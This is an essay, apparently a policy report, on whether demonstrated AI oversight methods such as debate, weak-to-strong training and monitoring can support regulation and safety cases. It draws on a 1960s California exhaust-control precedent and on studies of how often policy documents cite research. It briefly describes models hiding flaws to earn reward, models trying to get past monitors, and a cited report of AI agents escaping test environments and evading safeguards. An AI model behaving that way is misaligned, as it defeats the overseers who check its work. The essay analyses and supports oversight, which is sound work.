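# Demonstrated oversight methods as evidence for AI regulation and safety cases

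## Oversight methods, safety cases and the kinds of rule that could require them

An oversight method is a technique for checking or supervising what an AI system does, during training or in use. Researchers in universities, companies and government institutes regularly publish such methods, usually with an experiment in which the method caught errors or bad behaviour on a chosen set of tasks. The companies that build the most advanced models may or may not adopt them. A demonstration is a published result that shows an oversight method working in a stated setting, ideally at a stated cost. Some researchers hope that a demonstration will do good even if no developer adopts the method.

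A demonstrated oversight method could support both regulation and safety cases. If a method works and is affordable, officials can fairly ask companies to use it or match it, and companies can no longer reply that nobody knows how to do this kind of oversight. In a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use in a given setting, a demonstration would supply evidence for a step that otherwise rests on assertion. The regulatory use has some official support. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the state's governor commissioned, counts simulation and adversarial testing, alongside harms already observed, as evidence that policy should draw on.

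There are two doubts about this. Technical papers may rarely change law, in which case nobody with the power to act on the demonstration will read it. Or a run of promising results could persuade officials that the problem is under control, and they would then write weaker rules than if they had never seen the results. A related worry is safety-washing, which means presenting work or products as safer, or more concerned with safety, than they are. The Centre for Future Generations' *We have no Science of safe AI* describes one form of it, in which improvements in capability are treated as progress in safety. A demonstration could reassure officials too much even if the researchers were honest.

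### Supervising a system that outperforms its judges

Developers train current models partly by having people, or models standing in for them, rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. This works while the rater can tell good work from bad. When the rater has to judge a ten-thousand-line program or an unfamiliar proof, the rating starts to depend on how good the work looks. Work with a flaw that the rater misses gets the same reward as correct work, and work that hides a flaw well gets more than an admission of failure. Supervision after training has the same weakness, because a person who approves an AI agent's actions can stop only the ones she recognises as harmful.

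Scalable oversight methods are meant to keep working when the AI is more capable than the people judging it. Many use AI models to help with the judging. In 2024, it was an open question whether they would work on superhuman systems, according to the AI Security Institute's *Safety cases at AISI*. The institute (AISI), known until February 2025 as the AI Safety Institute, is a British government research body without regulatory powers.

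Debate is the method with the most developed theory. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then all at OpenAI, proposed it in 2018. Two AI systems take turns defending opposing answers to a question, and a weaker judge, human or machine, picks the winner. Training then rewards winning. The method relies on the assumption that a lie is harder to defend than to expose. Suppose the question is whether a set of accounts balances, and the judge has no time to read ten thousand entries. One debater says that it does. The other names a subtotal that is wrong, the first has to defend it, and the dispute narrows to a single entry that the judge can look up. Much depends on whether disputes narrow in this way, and on whether the judge gives more weight to the entry than to the rhetoric.

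A different approach trains a strong model (the student) on labels from a weaker one (the teacher), which stands in for the human supervisor, and tests whether the student avoids the teacher's mistakes. In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4 on labels from a model of roughly GPT-2's ability. They measured the share of the performance gap that the student recovered, (student − teacher) ÷ (ceiling − teacher), where the ceiling is the same strong model trained on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60 per cent, the ceiling is 90 and the student reaches 80, the student has recovered two thirds of the gap. On language tasks, with a training adjustment that let the student keep to its own confident answers, it came close to GPT-3.5's level. It recovered far less when predicting which of two chatbot replies people would prefer, which is a concern because that task is close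 to the one that matters in practice.

Monitoring is the automated checking of a model for signs of harmful behaviour. The monitor, often a smaller model, may read the system's outputs, its chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts) or the numerical activity inside its network. It gives each item a suspicion score and blocks anything above a threshold or sends it to a person for review. If a company's agents take 100,000 harmless actions a day and the monitor wrongly flags one per cent of them, it produces 1,000 false alarms a day. A higher threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more harmful actions. Monitors that read the chain of thought also depend on the written reasoning reflecting what drives the model's behaviour.

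### What a demonstration has to show

A regulator would want to know that the method works, where it works and what it costs.

To work, an oversight method must help the judge do better than the judge would alone. It must also hold up against a model that is trying to get past its overseers, and results from a cooperative model are little evidence of that. Researchers therefore appoint a red team, a group whose job is to break the method. A red team's failure is more informative the better the team is, and the AI Security Institute asks for positive grounds to believe that the team was capable and had reason to try hard.

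Where a method works is a question of external validity, the extent to which a test result holds outside the conditions in which researchers obtained it. This is a particular problem for scalable oversight, because somebody has to know the right answers to score the method, so experiments use questions that somebody can already answer. One workaround is "sandwiching", in which researchers pick a task that the model does better than its supervisors but worse than experts. The non-experts supervise the model with the method's help, and the experts grade the result. The AI Security Institute calls such tests only approximate. A superhuman system would outperform the experts too, so they could not grade the result in this way.

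Compute overhead, the usual measure of an oversight method's burden, is the extra computation the method needs as a share of what the system would otherwise use. A monitor that uses a twentieth as much computation per word as the model it monitors, and reads every word once, adds 5 per cent. A debate in which two copies of a model each write three times as much as a plain answer would need uses six times the original computation, an overhead of 500 per cent, not counting the judge. These percentages mean little unless the reader knows what computation they are a share of. A developer who uses debate only during training incurs the overhead once, and 500 per cent on a small part of training may add less computation than 5 per cent on every query for the life of the product. Compute overhead also leaves out reviewers' wages, added delay and the legitimate work that false alarms hold up.

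### Safety cases

Under the standard definition, which comes from the British Ministry of Defence, a safety case is a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. The case has a claim, an argument for the claim, and evidence for the argument.

A nuclear reactor is a simple example, with invented numbers. It needs electricity to pump cooling water even after it shuts down, so its operator has to plan for grid failures. The claim is that the pumps will lose all power in fewer than one grid failure in 5,000. The argument is that the site has two diesel generators, that either can drive the pumps, and that nothing likely to stop one would stop the other. The evidence is test logs in which each generator failed to start about once in 100 attempts, and site plans that show them in separate buildings. Multiplying the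 two failure rates gives one in 10,000, half the claimed limit. A competent reviewer will first examine whether the generators fail independently, because the multiplication is valid only if they do. At Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, a single tsunami knocked out nearly all the emergency generators.

A safety case applies only to a given environment, so one that holds for an inland site does not carry over to the coast. For this reason, *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) lists scope as a separate component. Buhl and colleagues trace safety cases to a reaction against an older approach, in which companies in energy, petrochemicals and transport showed safety by following design rules. Accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led critics to argue that rule-following gave companies too little reason to think about how their own plant might fail. Under the newer approach,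 the developer writes the case, a reviewer who is ideally independent examines it, and a board or regulator decides. The practice has spread, and Buhl and colleagues report that practitioners mostly think it works, but that there is little empirical evidence either way. They also report that critics say safety cases create false assurance because a sound case is so hard to write or review.

For AI, the same paper sketches a safety case whose objective is to keep the yearly chance of an event killing at least 1,000 people below one in ten million. The sketch uses an inability argument, which holds that the model could not cause such harm even if it tried, and relies on capability tests as evidence. Oversight methods play little part in it. They become important once a model is too capable for that argument to be convincing, because the developer must then argue either that safeguards will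 hold or that the model will not use its capabilities to do catastrophic harm. Monitoring is relevant to whether safeguards will hold, while debate, when used in training, is relevant to what the model is disposed to do. AISI researchers have since sketched a safety case around debate. Models may be close to that level of capability. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) cites recent incidents in which AI agents broke out of test environments, entered government systems and got past safeguards.

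### Four kinds of rule

How much a demonstration matters to the law depends on what the law demands.

A rule can require a specific method, for instance that any company running AI agents have a separate model check their actions before they take effect. Legislators can hardly write such a rule without a demonstration, because they would otherwise be ordering companies to use a technique that nobody has seen work. The demonstration's cost figure also helps them judge which companies could comply. The drawback is that companies must keep using the required method even after a better one arrives, and AI methods become outdated quickly. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) favors mandated transparency over prescriptive rules for this reason.

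A rule can set a required result and let the company choose the means. For example, it could limit the share of harmful actions that get past review. A demonstration shows that someone has met the limit or come close. It may also give the regulator a test procedure, which could prove more useful, since a limit is hard to enforce if nobody can measure compliance. A duty to submit a safety case is similar to this kind of rule, because the developer must argue for an outcome but may choose how to achieve it.

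A rule can set a general standard, such as reasonable care or the British test of what is reasonably practicable, under which a company must take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. A demonstration can then matter even if no legislator has heard of it, because after an accident a lawyer or inspector can point to the published method, with its 5 per cent overhead, and ask why the company didn't use it. Frontier AI law could move this way. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft US bill that would put a duty of care on AI firms, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants Britain to consider a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is open-ended in a somewhat similar way, because it refers to the "state of the art".

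Finally, a rule can require disclosure, as the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois mainly do. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), all three apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations and put their heavier duties on developers with revenue above $500 million a year. Those developers must publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risk, file a report before they deploy a new model, and notify the state of critical safety incidents. Readers of these documents can cite a demonstration and ask why a method that works at modest cost is missing from a company's framework, but the company need not answer. If the company does include the method, the Illinois law forbids materially false statements about whether it is complying, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and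 $3 million for later ones. Illinois alone also requires a yearly independent audit. American frontier AI statutes therefore give a demonstration less force than any other kind of rule would.

Several of the regimes are new or unfinished. Illinois's governor signed the state's act on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The promises six companies made in the White House accord now have deadlines but remain voluntary (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The closest Britain has to legislation is a cyber security bill, to which the government proposed an amendment on AI incidents in October, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. The Commons was still considering changes from the Lords on 24 November, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification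 rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

| Regime | Main instrument | Legal status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | AI Act, with the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | The Act is binding, and its duties on providers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The Code is a voluntary way to show compliance. |
| California | Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) | Binding; in force since January 2026 |
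| New York | RAISE Act, as amended | Enacted; takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois | Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) | Enacted; takes effect on 1 January 2027, with framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |
| United States, federal | White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Voluntary pledges by six companies |
| United Kingdom | None specific to frontier AI | No statutory framework; AISI tests models by voluntary agreement |

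## The case that a working demonstration raises what can be required

Companies usually know much more than government officials about whether they can meet a proposed safety requirement, because they have the engineers, the test results and the accounts. They can easily object that it can't be done or would cost too much, and officials have difficulty checking these claims. An official with no independent estimate will tend to require only what the companies already admit is possible.

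A demonstration from outside the industry gives officials an estimate of how much computation a safeguard needs. Suppose a proposed rule would require a second model to check every action by a company's AI agents, and developers reply that this would double their running costs. If a university group has published a monitor that catches most harmful actions using a few per cent of the computation, the developers have to explain why the result would not hold for their systems. They may have a good explanation, but they can give it only by disclosing details of those systems. Officials therefore learn something either way, even if no developer installs the monitor.

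The argument also applies to safety cases, which Buhl and colleagues suggest regulators could use to assess compliance. They think nobody yet knows how to reliably assure the safety of systems with much more dangerous capabilities, and they call for significant research into new techniques. A regulator can hardly require a convincing safety case if nobody knows how to write one. Researchers who developed the missing technique would expand what the regulator could require, even if they did not work for any of the companies concerned.

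### Five steps from demonstration to duty

A demonstration leads to a legal duty only if the method works, someone establishes what it costs, someone brings it to the people who write rules, they include it in a legal text, and someone enforces that text.

The first step, answering the objection that oversight can't be done, fails if the method works only in the experiment. A monitor that catches a clumsy red team may miss a more capable model, and a company that can show this can still raise the objection. The second step, answering the objection that oversight is too expensive, fails if researchers report accuracy without cost, or measure computation but not the staff time spent on false alarms. The company can then still claim that the method is too expensive, based on figures that only it has.

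The obstacle at the third step is that researchers write mainly for other researchers. A result can be sound and inexpensive to apply but unknown to everyone drafting the rule, or it can arrive a month after the consultation closes. The fourth step depends on the kind of law. Some legal tests have an obvious place for a demonstration. Section 111 of the US Clean Air Act ties certain emission limits to "adequately demonstrated" technology, and an American court can find a company negligent for omitting a precaution even if its whole industry does the same, as in the T.J. Hooper case about tugboats without radios. A disclosure law leaves much less room for a demonstration. At the fifth step, a company may install the required monitor but set its threshold so high that it never flags anything, and an inspector without technical staff will see only that a monitor is running.

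As an invented example, if each of the five steps had an 80 per cent chance of succeeding once the earlier ones had, the whole chain would succeed about one time in three. At 50 per cent a step, it would succeed about one time in thirty. Better research directly improves only the first two steps, so the value of a demonstration depends heavily on what other people have already done about the remaining three.

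### California's exhaust devices

In California in the 1960s, legislators had prepared most of those later steps before anyone had an approved device. The state was trying to reduce smog, much of it from car exhaust. In 1953 Kenneth Hahn, a Los Angeles County supervisor, asked the county's lawyer, Harold Kennedy, whether the county could require emission controls on cars. Kennedy replied that such a requirement would be "arbitrary, capricious, and void" until a satisfactory device was on the market, according to *Before the Muskie Act*, a history on the motoring site Ate Up With Motor. Hahn spent years writing to the carmakers to ask when one would be available. In 1958 a General Motors vice-president answered that the company's experimental devices were not yet commercially acceptable and that "the solution cannot be ordered by legislation."

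In December 1959 the state's health department announced limits of 275 parts per million for hydrocarbons and 1.5 per cent for carbon monoxide, cuts of 80 and 60 per cent from its estimate for uncontrolled cars. A 1960 law created a Motor Vehicle Pollution Control Board to test devices against these limits. The law had an unusual trigger, which Kennedy and Weekes explain in *Control of Automobile Emissions*. Nobody had to install a device until a year after the board had certified two of them.

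The requirement for two devices was partly meant to stop a single supplier from charging whatever it liked. The state's attorney general thought it was also meant to encourage research, since some 44 devices were in development when the legislature considered the bill. Opponents compared the requirement to withholding the Salk polio vaccine until somebody invented a competing one.

The prospect of a compulsory market attracted companies that did not make cars. Four partnerships applied for approval in 1961, three with catalytic converters and one with a burner that burned the fumes in a flame. According to *Autos*, a Time article from the period, the independent manufacturers spent about $20 million on development.

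The carmakers had made more progress than they admitted. By March 1962 Chrysler's engineers had concluded that they could meet the limits fairly cheaply, with a leaner fuel mixture and changes to the ignition timing. But the industry's trade association had a policy of members announcing and adopting pollution controls together, and Chrysler's rivals objected when it began testing its system on cars in California. In January 1964 an association committee, aware that the board would probably soon approve two devices, resolved to aim to introduce controls in the 1967 model year. The association announced that goal on 10 March. According to Ate Up With Motor, an internal memorandum from the previous day described the objective as "holding the line". Its author proposed that if the board approved two catalytic converters, the companies would have to argue that they lacked the engineering time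 to fit them to 1966 models.

On 17 June 1964 the board certified all four independent devices, and the duty took effect for 1966 models. On 12 August, General Motors, Ford, Chrysler and American Motors told the board that they would meet the requirements on most of their 1966 cars. The carmakers' *Separate Appendix to Defendants' Supplemental Memorandum* (1971), prepared for a court, reprints the board resolutions that give these dates. The board exempted models that made up about 2 per cent of expected sales because, it said, there was not yet a practical way to control them.

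No carmaker fitted any of the four devices to a new car. Chrysler used its own system, which the board approved in November 1964, and the others used air pumps, which it approved the following July. In September 1965 the board restricted the independents' certificates, because the legislature had ruled out compulsory maintenance and the board doubted that the devices would still meet the limits after a year of ordinary driving. The independents had lost their market, but the requirement their devices had triggered remained. This is close to what hopeful researchers mean when they say a method can do good without being adopted.

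The demonstration was also far from complete. The board's staff found no adequate durability data for the burner beyond 12,000 miles, no final warranty and no definitive price to the buyer. They recommended approval anyway, on condition that the makers send monthly progress reports. That was enough for new cars, but the missing price proved decisive for used cars. The legislature capped the cost at $65, and in March 1966 the head of Los Angeles County's air pollution agency recalled that the approved device would have sold for about $85 to $90. He told legislators that one independent maker seemed able to meet the cap but wanted some assurance about their plans before it put millions of dollars into production.

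How much the four devices achieved is debatable. They probably taught the carmakers little about engineering, since Chrysler had its solution two years earlier, and they brought compliance forward by one model year. But because of them, the carmakers no longer controlled the date. This mattered because the companies could also use their own demonstrations to delay regulation. In November 1959 they had volunteered to fit a cheap control for fumes from the crankcase, the part of the engine below the cylinders, and the research director of American Motors wrote privately that the timing might "possibly slow down any regulatory action".

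The Justice Department sued the carmakers in 1969, accusing them of conspiring to hold back pollution controls, and a group of states repeated the accusation in their *Plaintiffs' Memorandum on Choice of Substantive Law* (1972). The federal case ended in a consent agreement, so no trial settled whether there had been a conspiracy. Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of the United States* (1981) describes how the agreement barred the companies from taking a joint position on emission standards before regulators.

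The precedent is weaker for AI. The California board had a numerical standard and a standard driving cycle for testing devices against it, and certifying two devices triggered the legal requirement. Nobody has an equivalent number for AI oversight, such as an agreed share of harmful actions that a monitor must catch against an agreed adversary. The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois also contain no such trigger. A researcher who published an inexpensive and reliable oversight method tomorrow would have done what the four partnerships did, but there would be no board to certify the method and no statute to make it mandatory once certified.

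A legislature can also set a requirement before anyone has demonstrated how to meet it. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required cuts of 90 per cent in car emissions by the middle of the decade, although it was not clear how carmakers would achieve them, according to the National Academies' *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006). Ford told Congress that with existing technology it could not keep producing cars after 1 January 1975, according to an article on the website Resilience, but Congress passed the law anyway. The government later postponed the deadline, but catalytic converters for hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide arrived in 1975, and a version that also controlled nitrogen oxides followed in 1981.

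Earlier demonstrations may still have made such boldness easier. At federal hearings in 1971, public-interest groups answered the industry's doubts by pointing to deadlines it had resisted and then met. They may have had California in mind. An industry is easier to overrule once it has been wrong, or has misled people, about what it can do.

### What experts already think is feasible

The hopeful view assumes that doubt about feasibility is what holds rules back. Experts seem to have little such doubt about many AI safety measures. For *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) invited 303 specialists in AI safety, critical infrastructure, democratic processes, weapons of mass destruction, and discrimination to assess 27 measures that developers of large models could take, and 76 replied. Respondents could rate how much each measure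 would reduce four kinds of risk, or mark it "not feasible" if they thought the science was not ready.

At least 91 per cent of respondents thought each of the 27 measures was technically feasible. The table lists the eight that Uuk and colleagues singled out as priorities. Its middle column shows the lowest and highest levels of agreement across the four kinds of risk.

| Measure | Agreed that it would reduce risk | Thought it feasible |
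|---|---|---|
| Incident reports and sharing of security information | 70–91% | 98% |
| Risk assessments before deployment | 70–86% | 99% |
| Third-party model audits before deployment | 62–87% | 98% |
| Outside assessment of the developer's testing | 63–83% | 97% |
| Whistleblower protections | 66–75% | 99% |
| Risk-focused governance, such as board risk committees | 59–79% | 99% |
| Risk thresholds that trigger a halt | 51–78% | 97% |
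| Filtering of inputs and outputs | 51–84% | 98% |

If nearly every expert already thinks a measure is feasible, another paper showing this will add little. The obstacle to requiring it would have to be something else, such as cost, industry opposition or a lack of political interest.

The survey is weaker evidence on cost than on technical feasibility. Uuk and colleagues asked respondents to suppose that the law already required each measure, that companies implemented it well and that a capable regulator was checking, which assumes the last two of the five steps. A measure counted as "feasible" if scientific understanding was good enough for robust implementation, so a feasible measure could still be prohibitively expensive. People from industry, who were the most likely to object on cost, made up 17.2 per cent of those invited but only 7.9 per cent (six people) of those who answered.

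The choice of measures matters more. Most of the 27 are things an organisation can decide to do, such as reporting incidents or protecting staff who speak up, and they don't need a laboratory result to show they are feasible. Filtering inputs and outputs is the closest to monitoring in the sense used here. The list includes training on human feedback, but not debate or any other form of scalable oversight, which is meant to address the weaknesses of that training. The respondents' confidence is therefore consistent with Buhl and colleagues' view that nobody yet knows how to assure the safety of much more dangerous systems. A demonstration could still matter a good deal for those systems, even if it added nothing to the case for whistleblower protections.

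Legislation since the survey fits this division. The American frontier AI laws rely mainly on disclosure duties, and legislators passed them without waiting for a technical breakthrough. This could mean that a lack of proof was never the obstacle to requiring technical methods. Legislators may also have chosen disclosure because no technical method had good enough evidence behind it, as the hopeful view would predict. The two explanations lead to different predictions only when a technical method has already been convincingly demonstrated at a known, low price. If legislators still do not require such a method, its advocates can no longer blame a lack of proof.

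## The case that technical papers rarely change law

Sceptics expect legislators to ignore even a cheap and convincing method. In their view, laws respond to events, politics and what companies already do, and officials cite papers, if at all, to support decisions they had already made for other reasons.

The American drug law of 1938, for example, followed a mass poisoning. Congress had been considering a stronger drug law since 1933. In the autumn of 1937 a company sold a liquid medicine made with the solvent diethylene glycol, and more than 100 people died. Medical journals had already published reports that the solvent was toxic. Congress passed the law the following June.

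Existing practice matters because companies can hardly call a requirement impossible when leading companies already meet it. Anthropic published a framework for managing catastrophic risk in September 2023, other large developers followed, and California made such frameworks compulsory two years later. If most AI law develops like this, legislators will require an oversight method only after companies have adopted it, and demonstrating a method will do no good unless companies adopt it.

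The political part of the argument is about incentives. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) summarises the economist George Stigler's theory that regulation often serves the companies it covers, because each company has a lot at stake while each member of the public has little. Companies can shape regulation without bribery, through their greater expertise, people who move between government and industry, and their influence over which questions officials discuss. A demonstration from outside the industry reduces the advantage in expertise, but it doesn't change the movement of people or the companies' influence over what officials discuss.

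Opponents of a rule can also ask for more evidence as a delaying tactic, in which case another paper will not satisfy them. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a safety bill for the most advanced AI models, and called for an approach based on empirical evidence and science. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, count the veto among several recent calls for "evidence-based" AI policy. They accept that people make such calls for different reasons, but point out that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used similar language to delay regulation.

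This argument is weaker for oversight methods. The disputes that Casper and colleagues describe were mostly about whether a harm was real, whereas an oversight demonstration is evidence about a remedy. In 1964, California's carmakers found such evidence hard to dismiss because the state had decided in advance what would count as proof.

### How often AI policy documents cite AI research

Researchers in Warsaw tried to measure directly how often AI policy documents cite technical papers in *MAIR* (2021). They took 196 policy documents from databases kept by the OECD and the British foundation Nesta, and the records of 164,105 AI papers on arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before or instead of publishing them in a journal. Their software searched each policy document for a paper's arXiv number, or for its title together with an author's name. It found 202 links between 37 documents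 and 146 papers. About 19 per cent of the documents cited at least one of the papers, and just under 0.1 per cent of the papers were cited.

The second figure is less damning than it seems, because 196 documents can cite only a limited number of papers. Even if every document had cited ten papers that no other document cited, the share would have been only 1.2 per cent. Most AI papers also have nothing to do with policy. The 19 per cent is more informative, but the collection included national strategies, ethical principles and reports as well as laws, so a paper cited in it was not necessarily cited in a law.

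The Warsaw team also looked at explainable AI, the study of methods for showing why a model produced a particular output. Policy documents cited 16 of the 525 papers in the field's citation network, or about 3 per cent. This is about thirty times the rate for AI papers in general, although the 525 exclude papers with no citation links to the rest of the field. People writing about AI policy evidently did find some technical work when they cared about the subject, and the papers they cited were much more influential among researchers than papers picked at random.

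These figures are dated because the team last downloaded its policy documents in March 2021, a month before the European Commission proposed the AI Act and more than two years before OpenAI's experiments in using weak models to supervise stronger ones.

Later researchers have used far larger collections. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *How does scientific research influence policymaking?*, gathered nearly 10,000 AI policy documents and more than 1.6 million links between them and research articles, or about 160 links per document, compared with about one in *MAIR*. Much of the difference is probably because the Warsaw team looked only for AI papers on one website. Cao and colleagues found that the social sciences provide substantial support for AI policy in many areas, and that the natural sciences are becoming more involved. Cabral and Salles-Filho (2024), in *Mapping science in artificial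 intelligence policy development*, found that the research cited in AI policy documents comes mostly from prominent journals such as Nature and Science. Papers on oversight methods more often appear on arXiv, at conferences or on company websites, so people who write AI policy may seldom come across them, even though they cite other research.

Such totals don't show how often officials cite papers on debate or on training strong models with weak supervision. A direct test would be to search for those papers in the AI Act's preparatory documents, committee analyses of American state bills, and publications of NIST, the US standards agency. Even if the search found nothing, the ideas might still have reached the people who wrote those documents.

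### Citation rates in other sciences

Low rates of citation in policy documents are normal across the sciences. Fang, Dudek and colleagues (2024), in *Science cited in policy documents*, checked 18.3 million publications from 2010 to 2019 against Overton, a large database of documents written by or for policymakers. By June 2020, policy documents had cited 3.9 per cent of these publications at least once. *How relevant is climate change research for climate change policy?* (2022) gives a similar figure, about 5 per cent, for papers published between 1996 and 2019. The table shows how much the rate varied in Fang and colleagues' data.

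| Type of publication | Share cited in at least one policy document |
|---|---|
| Social sciences and humanities | 12.3% |
| Life and earth sciences | 6.0% |
| Biomedical and health sciences | 5.7% |
| Mathematics and computer science | 0.9% |
| Physical sciences and engineering | 0.6% |
| Conference papers, all fields | 0.4% |

Oversight research falls into two of the least cited groups, since it is computer science and often appears in conference proceedings. It is also recent, and citations in policy documents take years to accumulate. Policy documents had cited 6.5 per cent of the publications from 2010 but only 0.8 per cent of those from 2019. This delay is a particular problem for AI, where a method can become outdated before anyone in government cites it.

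Physics, like oversight research, mostly affects policy through technology. *The selective use of physics knowledge in policy* (Lee and Yoon, 2026) found that American and intergovernmental policy documents had cited 1,156 of 435,253 physics papers, or 0.3 per cent. Yet physics has had a considerable effect on the regulation of nuclear power and radio.

Government documents cite research much less often than documents from think tanks or intergovernmental organisations. In *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy*, Murat, Fang and colleagues (2026) examined all 17.5 million policy documents that Overton held in June 2025. Only 4.7 per cent of government documents cited any scholarly work, compared with 20.9 per cent from intergovernmental organisations and 31.0 per cent from think tanks. The rate was lowest for documents on legal topics, which were more likely to refer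 to other policy documents. A new oversight method is therefore more likely to appear first in a think tank's report, or in a review such as the International AI Safety Report, than in a legislature's publications. Cao and colleagues likewise found that intergovernmental organisations are important intermediaries between AI research and policy.

Who wrote a paper also matters. *Influential scientists shape knowledge flows between science and IGO policy* (Asatani, Iwata and colleagues, 2025) found that intergovernmental organisations had directly cited only 0.71 per cent of papers published since 2015, but the chance of citation rose above 10 per cent if any co-author had already written eight or more papers cited by these organisations. In climate modelling, just 258 scientists produced 30 per cent of the cited literature, and 97 of them had contributed to reports by the Intergovernmental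 Panel on Climate Change.

Asatani and colleagues then paired papers by these influential climate modellers with papers by others on nearly identical topics. Policy documents cited 50 per cent of the influential modellers' papers and 28 per cent of the others. The comparison is partly circular, because the researchers had identified the influential scientists by counting their policy citations, but it still fits the sceptical view that officials listen to people they know. Citations in data science and AI were spread over more authors, with no central group of collaborators. That may make it easier for a newcomer to be heard, but it also leaves officials with no obvious group of experts to ask about a new oversight method.

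### Why citation counts mislead

Citation counts miss a good deal of influence. Statutes seldom cite anything but other laws, and officials may read a paper without mentioning it in what they publish. Murat and colleagues offer this as one possible reason for the low citation rate in government documents. Compute thresholds and capability evaluations started as technical ideas and are now in AI law, but few people could trace their origins by reading the statutes.

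People also bring ideas into government when they take jobs there. Geoffrey Irving, who helped devise debate as an oversight method, later became chief scientist of the AI Security Institute. Counting citations in British legislation would miss this kind of influence.

A policy document may cite a paper that cites another paper, and so on. These chains of citations link so much of science to policy that they can't be used to distinguish the papers that mattered from those that everyone ignored. Asatani and colleagues found that such chains connect 93.3 per cent of papers to at least one intergovernmental policy document, and 71.2 per cent of papers in information science within three steps.

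Citation counts can also exaggerate influence, because some cited papers had no effect on the policy. *Quantifying the Relevance of Youth Research Cited in the US Policy Documents* (Mokarrama and Alhoori, 2025) reviews earlier studies of why policy documents cite research. In one sample of 885 policy documents, about a third of the mentions of scholarly work summarised findings and another third supported policy claims. Readers cannot tell from a supporting citation whether the paper persuaded the writer or the writer made the claim first and looked for a reference later. In another study, every reference in a set of Australian policies on transport injury compensation served to support the policy, and the policies made little use of research evidence.

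Even a citation that reflects real interest may have no further effect. Lee and Yoon measured a policy document's influence by how often other policy documents cited it. Officials cited broad, interdisciplinary physics unusually often, but documents citing it were not significantly more influential than others. Documents that cited geophysics were about 24 per cent more influential, which Lee and Yoon think is probably because climate change is politically prominent. If they are right, the extra influence came from the politics of the subject, as sceptics would expect. *Which kind of research papers influence policymaking* (2025) warns that a correlation between a paper's academic standing and its policy citations does not show which caused the other, since attention from policymakers may attract academic citations.

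Citation counts are still useful in certain fields. In *Overton*, Szomszor and Adie (2022) found that the Overton database's records agreed with what researchers had told British funders about their influence on policy, and that its citation counts correlated with expert assessments of research impact in some disciplines. Adie works for Overton, so this is not an independent check. They list health, economics, social care and the environment among the topics they consider well covered, but do not mention computing.

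The evidence justifies pessimism about the average paper, but it is much weaker evidence about a demonstration designed for regulators, with a stated cost and a setting they recognise, because most of the papers counted were never meant to influence policy. Asatani and colleagues found that papers citing no research already used in policy had a 0.25 per cent chance of a policy citation, compared with 30 per cent for papers citing more than eight such works. The difference probably reflects the choice of subject, since adding references to a paper would not produce it. Researchers can choose to work on questions that officials are already asking.

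### Settling a decision or changing how officials see a problem

Carol Weiss, an American scholar of how governments use research, distinguished two ways research can affect policy. In instrumental use, officials have a decision to make and a finding helps to settle it. In what she called enlightenment, research gradually changes how officials think about a problem, often without their remembering where the ideas came from. *The political use of knowledge in the policy process* (Daviter, 2015) recounts how early researchers looked for instrumental use and found very little. Weiss argued that they had been looking for the wrong thing. She wrote in a 1977 article, quoted by Carrie Conaway, that officials use research "less to arrive at solutions than to orient themselves to problems."

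An agency might be deciding whether to require companies to monitor their AI agents. If its staff write the requirement because they read that a monitor catches most harmful actions at 5 per cent compute overhead, the use of that research is instrumental. Enlightenment would be less visible. Officials who had thought AI safety meant testing a model before release might come to think that somebody also has to supervise it afterwards. They would start asking companies how they supervise their models, but no single paper would have caused the change.

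Monitoring is the better candidate for instrumental use. A red team can measure how many harmful actions a monitor misses and an engineer can measure what monitoring costs, so a regulator could put both numbers in a rule or guidance. Debate is more likely to influence policy through enlightenment for now. Officials can't yet require it with any confidence, but they can learn from the research that a human reviewer may be unable to judge a very capable system's work, and that a developer who relies on human review needs to address this problem.

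Daviter describes the political scientist Paul Sabatier's finding that technical knowledge is most likely to affect policy when politicians have delegated a decision to experts and the question has a fairly clear scientific answer. Even then, it tends to affect the choice of means more than anyone's basic view of the problem. This suggests that oversight research is more likely to influence technical standards, codes of practice and regulators' guidance than legislation. Sceptics could be right about statutes and still underestimate how much research affects the documents that explain how to comply with them.

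Enlightenment is slow, and Weiss thought that decision-makers might take five or ten years, or longer, to respond to consistent evidence. By that estimate, the 2018 debate proposal would only now be starting to influence officials. A particular monitor will be obsolete long before officials respond to evidence about it, although the idea that one model should check another's actions could outlast it. Weiss also thought that research has the best chance of being used when it "disturbs few social arrangements and institutional interests". A low compute overhead could therefore answer the objection about cost and give companies less reason to oppose the idea.

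Daviter argues that knowledge sometimes changes policy much faster when organisations are competing for authority over an issue, because each has a reason to look for research that supports its claim. The argument is theoretical, and Daviter does not estimate how often this happens. But responsibility for frontier AI is unsettled in many countries, and an agency that wanted it could use a working monitor to argue that it was able to supervise AI agents. The demonstration would then affect the law fairly quickly, though only because the agency already had a political use for it.

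## The case that oversight research reassures regulators and weakens rules

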